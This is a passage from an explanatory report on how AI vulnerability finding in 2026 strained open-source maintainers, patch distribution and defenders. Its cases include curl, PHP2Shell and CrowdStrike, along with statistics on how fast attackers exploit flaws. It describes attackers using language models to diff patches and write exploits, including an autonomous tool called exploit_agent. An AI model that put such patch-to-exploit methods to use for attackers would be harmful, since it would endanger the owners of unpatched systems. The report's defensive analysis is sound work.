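VulnCheck also questioned how the share of findings confirmed as real could have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 percent while duplicates and withdrawals were accumulating. Under Anthropic's definitions, the rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and a real bug counts as a success even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer will not fix it. Duplicates therefore cannot lower the rate. The rate shows that the models usually describe real bugs, but not that those bugs are worth a maintainer's time.

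In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Garrity was therefore mistaken to treat the rise in duplicates as proof of an earlier warning that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Findings that outsiders had already reported are among the 419 withdrawn entries, mixed in with retractions and corrections. The warning was still reasonable, because by September maintainers had patched 18 of the publicly revealed flaws before Anthropic told them about the problem.

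The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it leaves out what companies in Project Glasswing found and fixed in their own code. Neither 217 nor 629 measures the whole project. VulnCheck's complaint that the public records disagree is better supported. In September, the main ledger listed 82 CVEs, while Anthropic's separate CVE list had 70. Even the higher patch count is small after seven months. Although patches come late, Anthropic itself calls them a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed findings.

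### Curl

Curl has more than 20 billion installations, by the project's count. People and machines have tested it for years, and its maintainers answer reports unusually quickly, so it should be better prepared than most projects.

curl's trouble with AI began with reports of flaws that did not exist, often from people hoping for a reward. LWN describes how Stenberg tried to stop them. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

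By spring, reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared, probably in large part because models had improved, though ending the rewards may also have helped. The reports that replaced them were usually correct and far more numerous. Stenberg calls this "high volume, high quality" and considers it a much harder problem, because a project cannot in good conscience ignore a real vulnerability.

The scan with Claude Mythos Preview in May added little to the security team's workload. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the team spent several hours on the scan's five claimed vulnerabilities and accepted one. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight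 to ten months.

In July the team refused all vulnerability reports for a month so its members could recover. They caught up on new features and documentation, and some took holidays. Paying customers did not object, and Stenberg thought it was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

A much more serious report arrived on 15 September. Luna Tong of Anthropic had used OSS Scanner, a service the company was about to launch, to find a flaw in how curl uploads files. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept using memory it had already released, and in rare conditions the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. The curl project had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021. The team confirmed this one within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks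 to six, but the fix did not come out until 14 October, 29 days after the report. Stenberg did not want to introduce new mistakes by rushing, and the extra time let the team fix other flaws in the same release.

That release closed 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg then prepared 55 patches for three older versions of curl, according to the 16 October 2026 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*. Meanwhile, one member had left the security team. Two days after the release, the team had already confirmed five more vulnerabilities.

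About ten new reports then came in every day for several days, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. A year earlier, that many would have taken about three weeks to arrive. The team decided that, from 26 October, reporters should post low- and medium-severity flaws in curl's public bug tracker and use the private channel only for high and critical ones. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets outsiders help assess reports and check fixes. Each report still takes as much work as before. The rule also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, a risk that Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid.

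Curl could not simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because if it refuses to assign a CVE number to a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else can assign the number. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urged other projects to adopt similar rules because many were "drowning in vulnerability reports".

Curl also signed up for OSS Scanner, and on 5 November an automated email delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

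| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the flaw it described. Before the curl team had finished its review, VulnCheck cited an interim count as evidence against Anthropic's accuracy figures. At that point, the team had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The final verdicts are consistent with both VulnCheck's criticism and Anthropic's figures. Only 11 percent of the reports described vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the team had recently raised, but 91 percent described a real problem, close to the 94 percent that the security firms confirm under their broader definition.

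By 18 November, less than two weeks after the 41 real problems arrived, the team had dealt with all but 11. Curl can repair code quickly, but the work is constant and much of it brings little benefit, since many of the bugs involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg reports that the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. In May, the total for curl's whole history was 188.

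Curl is also better staffed than many projects, because Stenberg works on it full time. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, announced in October that they would stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg thinks a new team is unlikely to appear by then. There may be nobody to fix flaws that machines find in Mbed TLS after that date.

### Owners who fix their own code

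Repair went much faster where companies scanned their own software. In its May update, Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Security, its scanning tool for businesses, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the flaws on the dashboard.

Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* explains that each finding comes with a severity, a confidence level, steps to reproduce the problem and a proposed fix. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, people still review these fixes because nothing takes effect without the owner's approval.

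The two rates are hard to compare. Anthropic did not say how many companies took part, how many findings they left unfixed or how serious the flaws were. No one has independently checked the 2,100. Companies scanning their code for the first time may also have had many easy problems to fix. But a better model cannot explain the difference, because the customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which is weaker than Mythos Preview.

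Anthropic's explanation is that companies fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company that finds a bug in its own code avoids much of the work that curl's team does for each report. It doesn't have to judge a stranger's claim and, if the software is private, it doesn't have to write a public advisory or repair old versions for outside users.

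Paid staff probably matter just as much. Firefox is open source and has to go through public releases, yet Mozilla's large team fixed hundreds of security bugs in April. That suggests open-source software can keep pace with AI bug discovery if enough people work on it.

### Attempts to speed up repair

The simplest remedy is to send a patch with the report. Stenberg encourages this and says that even a patch that gets 80 percent of the way is valuable. Some of the patches sent with curl's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Maintainers also have to review the patches they receive, and about one in five patches from the best agents of early 2026 was wrong despite passing every automatic check. After a sharp rise in AI-assisted contributions, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

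Proof that a flaw is real may save more time than a patch. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, the encryption library, says that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. Pogorelec (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* as saying that Anthropic's reports, including unedited ones from its models, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Long reports remain a problem, and the curl project now asks reporters in its disclosure policy to explain a flaw briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written text.

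OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October, removes the delay caused by human validation. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this validation as the bottleneck, so projects that join receive findings without it. Each project can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker could control and how the project rates severity. Unvalidated findings carry no 90-day deadline, and a project can pause the reports or leave.

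Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged 85 real and new enough to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Curl's results look worse partly because Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings in curl as low severity and the other as medium, and because curl's maintainers applied their own definition of a vulnerability. A scanner can be accurate about serious flaws and still report mostly trivial ones in a well-tested project.

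The service gets reports to maintainers sooner, but maintainers still have to check them. Anthropic acknowledges this in *OSS Scanner*, its guide for projects, which recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Curl met that condition better than most, but Stenberg is considering leaving if the findings stay so minor. If curl had joined earlier, though, it might have learned of September's serious flaw through the service.

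Several funders are trying to give maintainers more help. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, manages the money with the Open Source Security Foundation. According to the Atlantic Council, the grants are meant specifically for triage and repair. Alpha-Omega also arranged the scan of curl with Mythos Preview, and since May it has worked with Anthropic to help maintainers process reports.

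Anthropic will put part of its Defender Advantage Fund, $35 million in model credits, toward patching known vulnerabilities, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds that the company has supported two coordinated repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle.

It is too early to say how much these programs have achieved. The dashboard is only a rough indicator, and its pace stayed at three or four patches a day from May to November. Patching might have been slower without the extra help, and money for new staff takes time to have an effect.

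Another approach is to remove risky code instead of repairing it. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source programs. The attack surface is the part of a program that an outsider can reach. The security researcher Halvar Flake called reducing it "the one thing that reliably works". Turning off a feature that few people use can remove flaws before anyone finds and reports them, but a maintainer still has to decide which users would miss the feature.

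## From published fix to protected system

A maintainer's work on a flaw usually ends with a release. Most users are still vulnerable at that point, because Linux distributions, product vendors and the organizations that run the software have to act before the fix reaches users' machines. The maintainer has no authority over any of these groups.

### The steps after a release

A distributor such as Debian or Red Hat builds the new code into a package for its own system. A vendor whose product contains the software then adds the package to the product, tests it and publishes an update. The organization that owns the machines has to notice the update, work out which machines need it, and test whether it breaks anything. It then waits for a maintenance window, such as one night a month when it allows interruptions, before installing the update and restarting the affected programs.

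Suppose the distributor takes one day, the vendor takes 14, the owner's tests take seven, and the owner has a maintenance window every 30 days. An update that passes the tests at a random point in this cycle waits 15 days on average, so the machine gets the fix about 37 days after release. Weekly windows would cut the total to about 25 days.

Some owners do not know what they have to update. DeSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security business, writes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that staff in organizations with weak security programs may still track flaws in local spreadsheets and overlook whole systems, including the servers that manage everyone's logins. DeSouza recommends giving every machine a named owner and setting repair deadlines based on how serious and exposed a flaw is.

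### How long organizations take

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers some of the most urgent flaws, which attackers were already using in firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar devices at the edge of a network. Organizations fully fixed only about 54 percent of these flaws over the year, and the median time to fix one was 32 days. Organizations probably take longer to fix less urgent flaws.

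Orca Security reports that 77 percent of organizations leave high- or critical-severity flaws in their containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run) for more than 90 days. The figure comes from anonymized data on the live systems of 1,079 organizations in the United States and Europe (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*). Automatic records are more reliable than a survey, but Orca sells tools for finding such flaws, and the organizations it sampled are probably its customers.

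The 77 percent is also a share of organizations, so it does not show how long a typical flaw lasts. A company that fixes 999 flaws in a day and forgets one counts the same as a company that fixes none. Counting by organization helps explain why Orca Security found 46 percent of organizations still exposed to Log4Shell, when Contrast Security had found it in only 12 percent of Java applications. If each application independently has a 12 percent chance of containing the flaw, an organization with five has a 47 percent chance that at least one is affected.

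Orca also found 29 percent of organizations vulnerable to React2Shell, a critical flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Its report appeared about four months after the flaw became public. Toomey's *Key learnings from the 2026 State of DevSecOps study* reports that Datadog, another company that monitors software, studied tens of thousands of applications and found known exploitable flaws in the running services of nearly every organization. These counts make the average owner look slower to patch than it is, but they matter because an attacker may need only one forgotten copy of the vulnerable software.

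### Fixed in the main code, open in the release

Sometimes the owner has nothing to install. A project usually develops new features in its main code while it supports one or more released versions. A fix in the main code protects users of a release only after someone copies it to that release, which developers call backporting. If nobody does, the flaw remains in the version they run, while anyone can read the fix in the project's public history. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca, calls this a backport gap.

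In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi described his search for security fixes that had not been copied to older, still-supported versions of software. In the cases he saw, the maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw. Their changes often cited a security advisory number, which made the most serious missing fixes easy to find. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting is largely manual. Some projects had a label for changes that needed backporting but never used it, and in others the automation did not work properly.

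Nisimi says his scans found gaps "in the thousands", including serious ones in well-known projects. He gave this number in conversation, and an automated search can produce false matches, so it indicates the scale only roughly. The danger is clearer, because an attacker can run the same search. A maintainer could run it too, and copying an existing fix is often much easier than writing a new one. In March, FreeBSD added its fix to seven supported branches in 23 minutes.

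### PHP in October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, released patches for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. PHP runs on 69.3 percent of the websites whose server language is known, according to a W3Techs survey cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the history of one flaw. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In one common setup, this let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. A developer had noticed signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, Calif and OpenAI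 independently reported the same underlying fault with proof that it could be exploited, and the security release followed 71 days later.

The developers had kept the flaws secret while they prepared the fix. They gave distributors the patches early under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The release was due on 22 October, but the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, so the developers released the patches a day early.

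PHP's developers publish source code, which most people do not install directly. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who worked on the response for the PHP Foundation, described how a fix gets from the source code to users' systems.

| Who | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| PHP's developers | Fix every place where the fault occurred, release four supported versions, and supply limited fixes for three older ones |
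| Linux distributions and publishers of standard container images | Build new packages and images |
| Makers of products and images based on these | Rebuild and publish their own |
| Web hosts and other server owners | Find their copies of PHP, install the update and check that it worked |

The chain depended on a few individuals. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepares PHP packages that let administrators update large numbers of servers without compiling the code themselves. According to EconoTimes, he told The Atlantic that without him the work would have taken longer and that some administrators "wouldn't have the skills". InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how server owners spent the day of the release checking their machines for PHP, looking for the right package and confirming that they had the fixed version.

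One distributor, Chainguard, broke the embargo by publishing patched images more than six hours early. That helped its customers but gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most people could install it. Dusch objected to a security company that would "leave most of the people exposed".

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. If that exploit worked, a server whose owner installed the patch 30 days after its release was exposed for 34 days.

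Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts on its network in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. Censys' *PHP2Shell* reports that government agencies in Europe did the same with some websites, and estimates that millions of internet-facing services were at risk. Disconnecting a server protects it immediately, but its users lose the service. Teams in the 2016 contest faced a similar tradeoff, since they lost points when they took a program down to patch it.

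The mass break-ins that many people expected had not happened by late October. One researcher's honeypots, which are decoy servers, recorded 35 successful attacks, but their setup made the attack easier. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organization (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, partly credits the embargo, which let the biggest hosts install the fix first, and partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The two effects are hard to separate, but Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster, which suggests that the difficulty of exploiting the flaws mattered a good deal.

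Whittaker still considered much of the internet vulnerable on 30 October. PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, so their owners must upgrade to a newer version or get a fix from someone else (Censys, *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*). On 23 October PHP's developers disclosed another flaw, which Dusch considered minor by comparison, and advised even owners who had updated to turn off one setting until a patch was ready. They were still preparing that patch on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

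OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that governments should pay for upstream work and also press vendors and operators to install the fixes. PHP's experience supports both recommendations, because the PHP Foundation's paid developers could set aside all other work to write the fix but could not install it on anyone's server.

### Where protection already arrives within hours

Many people receive security fixes automatically. Chrome downloads updates in the background and applies them when the browser restarts. Phones work much the same way when one company controls both the software and the updates. In 2023 Apple began sending iPhones small security fixes between its regular updates. That July it withdrew one within hours because it stopped some websites from displaying properly, and released a corrected version two days later.

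Cloud services can be faster still, because the provider installs the fix on its own servers and customers may never notice. Because one host can protect many websites this way, OpenAI and the security company Wiz helped PHP's team contact large cloud hosts before the release.

When owners cannot patch at once, a web application firewall can protect them in the meantime. It sits between the internet and a website and rejects requests that look like a known attack. Dusch's team worked with Cloudflare and other firewall vendors so that the vendors could have rules in place before release day. One new rule can cover all of a vendor's customers within minutes, with no change to their servers. However, the rule does not protect sites without such a firewall, and attackers may find a variant that it does not block. Owners still need to install the patch to remove the flaw.

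Filters can also cause failures. In December 2025, while Cloudflare was changing its firewall to protect customers from React2Shell, its engineers turned off an internal testing tool through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. The change triggered an old bug, and websites that accounted for roughly 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

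### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known failure of a fast protective update came from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows machines new rules meant to detect recent methods of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the rules used 21 input fields, but the part of Falcon that ran them supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the last field, it read past the end of the list. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

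An automatic checker had approved the rules because it also assumed there would be 21 fields. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they used rules that accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never had to read that field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then they had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike said that 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

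The company had sent the rules to all its customers at once. It now uses staged releases, which send an update to a small group first, and gives customers more control over timing. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers, and everyone else would have received correct rules a few hours late.

Whether such a wait is worthwhile depends on how fast attacks arrive. Suppose one update in 10,000 crashes every machine that installs it, and a break-in costs an owner 20 times as much as a crash. Waiting an hour is then worthwhile if attackers would break into fewer than one in 200,000 unprotected machines in that time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an owner might test most updates first and yet install a fix for a fast-spreading attack immediately. In the PHP case, most owners could apparently have tested the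 fix for a day without harm, though nobody could know that on 21 October.

Attackers also sometimes take over a popular library and publish a malicious version, which people install as a routine update. Orca describes one campaign that affected more than 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organizations use third-party libraries within a day of their release, before others have had much time to notice a bad one. Waiting a week would avoid many of these attacks, but it would also delay security fixes. An organization can install those fixes sooner only if it can tell which releases contain them, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

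### Patching without permission

In July 2003, Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw. In August, a worm called Blaster began to spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch. A week later, another worm, Welchia, broke into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch without the owners' permission, and restarted the machines. Its unknown author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

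Every computer infected with Welchia sent test messages to large numbers of addresses to find new machines, and this traffic overwhelmed networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It installed Microsoft's own patch, which generally worked, so most of the harm came from how the worm spread and from unplanned restarts. The worm gave owners no notice, so they could not test the patch or choose when to install it, and their administrators had to treat Welchia as one more infection.

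Permission to change a system can come from someone other than its owner. In April 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete back doors that attackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers, without asking the owners. The FBI removed only the back doors and left the owners to patch the underlying flaws. This was slower than fixing everything at once, but the FBI avoided installing updates on servers whose setup it did not know.

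Automatic updates rely on a more ordinary kind of consent. People who use Chrome or an iPhone accept the maker's updates in advance, and they can usually delay or refuse them. This works well when a failed update means restarting a browser. The owner of a hospital scanner or a factory controller has more reason to insist on testing each change first, even if the system stays vulnerable for longer.

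### Flaws that no quick patch can mend

Some machines never receive a fix. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, points out that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and company appliances. Their owners may not know PHP is there, and they depend on the manufacturer for an update. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device, the owners can only replace it or keep it off untrusted networks. Sanabria considers such devices a low risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them. DeSouza recommends similar measures for medical and industrial equipment that its operators cannot patch.

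Weaknesses in a cryptographic design are harder to repair, because the program may be following the design correctly. For example, the signer of a digital signature and everyone who checks it must use the same method, so replacing the method means changing all of their software, and often certificates and chips as well. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a method then used in most website certificates, was weaker than intended. The main browsers stopped accepting those certificates in 2017.

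HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, avoided this problem because nobody had deployed it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. A key meant to withstand 2¹²⁸ steps of work would then withstand only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The model found the attack in 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

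A 30-day disclosure deadline would make little sense if a model found a similar weakness in a widely used method, since no maintainer could release a fix in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses that their models found, which the companies say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

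## How fast attackers exploit flaws

An owner who takes a month to install a patch is not harmed if attackers need two months to exploit the flaw. Security companies measure attackers' speed as time to exploit, the number of days from the publication of a flaw or its patch to the first known attack. The figure is negative when the attack comes first, as with PHP2Shell, where it was minus four days.

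### What the figure leaves out

Attacks may begin earlier than investigators know. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes criminals who broke into companies through Oracle's business software. They were using a flaw by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, but there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. Using the earlier date would lower the time to exploit by 30 days. Firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network usually cannot run the software that detects intrusions, so attacks on them are even harder to date.

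Analysts also differ on the starting date. Some count from the patch and others from the publication of the CVE entry, which may come weeks later. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, as saying that getting a CVE number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. If attackers exploit a flaw 10 days after its patch and the CVE entry appears 21 days after the patch, the time to exploit is 10 days counted from the patch and minus 11 days counted from the CVE entry.

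Averages also mix zero-days with n-days. If attackers exploited three flaws 70 days before a patch was released and seven others 20 days after, the mean time from patch to exploitation would be minus seven days, even though owners had 20 days to patch most of the flaws. If investigators then learned that one of the three early attacks had begun 100 days sooner than they thought, the mean would fall to minus 17 days, though no attacker had become faster.

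Attackers never exploit most flaws, so time to exploit can't be measured for them. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws with new evidence of attacks was 1.4 percent of the number of CVEs published, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

### From 63 days to minus seven

The best-known figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) puts Mandiant's average at around 63 days for 2018 and 2019. Mandiant's own reports give 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. The average fell below zero in 2024 and reached minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's latest annual report.

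Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes the latest mean to show that attackers often use flaws a week before a patch exists. Attackers do often exploit flaws before they are patched, but the mean does not show that they usually do, or that they have become quicker at using patches. Google counted 127 exploited flaws and 90 zero-days in 2025, so about 70 percent of the flaws in its data were probably zero-days. With that mix, the mean depends mostly on how long attackers kept their zero-days secret.

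VulnCheck keeps a much larger list. In the first half of 2026, it recorded the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws. The median time from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The table groups the flaws by how soon the attacks came.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
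| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Attacks on or before the day a flaw was published became slightly less common, so VulnCheck's data do not confirm the continued fall in Mandiant's average. But in six months of 2026, attackers began using almost as many flaws one to 31 days after publication as they did in all of 2025. This change most hurts owners who patch within a few weeks.

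VulnCheck and Mandiant can both be right. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's data are in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those are in WordPress plugins. Mandiant probably sees more of the costly break-ins at large organizations, where zero-days are more common.

### Google's study of September 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, is the most detailed comparison so far of discovery and exploitation. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

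The study also compares flaws that AI probably found with all the others. Google used its own risk ratings instead of the standard severity scores. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main results:

| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |

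These percentages leave about 3 percent of each group with higher ratings. The most dangerous flaws were therefore about equally rare in both groups, and AI-found flaws were more serious on average because fewer were trivial. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes the rise to more vendors being affected and to some vendors disclosing many flaws at once (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

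Known exploitation also grew. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to about 18. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, but the average was only about nine before August, which had 22. N-days rose from roughly three a month to seven, accounting for more than half of the total increase.

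Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI tools analyze patches and published exploits than to search for new flaws. This could explain the increase in n-days, but the monthly counts cannot show which attackers used AI.

Google also acknowledges that public records undercount the flaws AI finds, and that researchers tend to point their agents at critical systems, which would make the findings look more serious whatever tool they used. It describes attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet a trend. Its main example is a flaw that an agent from Hacktron AI discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Although the agent was working for defenders, attackers also learned where to look from the disclosure.

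Other counts show less growth in attacks. VulnCheck's total for the first half of 2026 rose 10 percent from the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose 45 percent. Rapid7, another security company, counted 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter, about as many as before, although disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws had doubled in a year to 8,539. In July, The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported no increase in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

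That catalogue is a poor measure of the total. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against real but vulnerable machines it runs as decoys. The government had listed only 12 of them. The other counts also end before August, when Google saw its jump in zero-days. There was probably some increase during 2026, but Google's figure of about 70 percent is at the high end.

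### Zero-days

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 100 in 2023 and 78 in 2024. All 90 had patches by the time of the review, so attackers may also have used others that nobody had found.

For several years before 2026, attackers exploited between 60 and 100 flaws a year, with no sign of a surge from AI. In the first eight months of 2026 they exploited about 11 a month, for a total of about 88, almost as many as in all of 2025.

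Most zero-days still seem to come from well-funded groups. For the first time, Google attributed more of them to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state spies. It linked only nine to criminals seeking money. If AI makes zero-days much easier to find, a rise in the criminal share would be a natural sign of it.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Anyone who compares the code before and after a patch can see which lines changed. FreeBSD's new length check, for example, showed that earlier versions had copied the data without checking its length. An attacker still has to find a way to reach that code and write a reliable exploit, but no longer has to search the whole program for the flaw. Open-source developers work in public, so their fixes are often visible before users can install them.

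Developers could once hope that few people would notice a security fix in a large project. Most of the project's many changes were unrelated to security, and reading them all took skilled people a lot of time. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) argues that this protection is disappearing, because more of the changes are now security fixes and a model can assess each one cheaply.

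In a quick test, jefftk showed three models a Linux patch with its description, and all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the changed code, one model rated it as certainly a security fix, one as probably and one as probably not. Each model had a single run, and jefftk did not test any changes that weren't security fixes, so the result is little evidence of how many false alarms such a search would produce.

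Madhavapeddy cites a 2024 experiment in which Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one (7 percent) without them.

### How attackers have used AI

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group planned to use it widely against a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check many services require after a password. The Next Web describes the flaw as a logic error in code that looked correct to ordinary scanners.

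Google was highly confident that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained an invented severity score, textbook formatting and unusually detailed help text. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

Google discovered the exploit before the planned attack and told the vendor, which released a patch. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that this "may have prevented" the attack. The attackers had also made mistakes that probably interfered with their exploit. As with Big Sleep's interception in 2025, it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise, though this time Google had the attackers' code to examine.

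In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a separate campaign hit hundreds of organizations. The monitoring company GreyNoise believes those attackers also used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they took control of an organization's whole Windows network within minutes of first getting in.

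In November, Google reported a tool that ran without needing a person at each step. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls this a significant threshold. The tool, exploit_agent, watched for patches to popular web applications, used several language models to work out what each patch had fixed, and then wrote and ran an exploit (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it had seen no fully autonomous attack of this kind on real targets.

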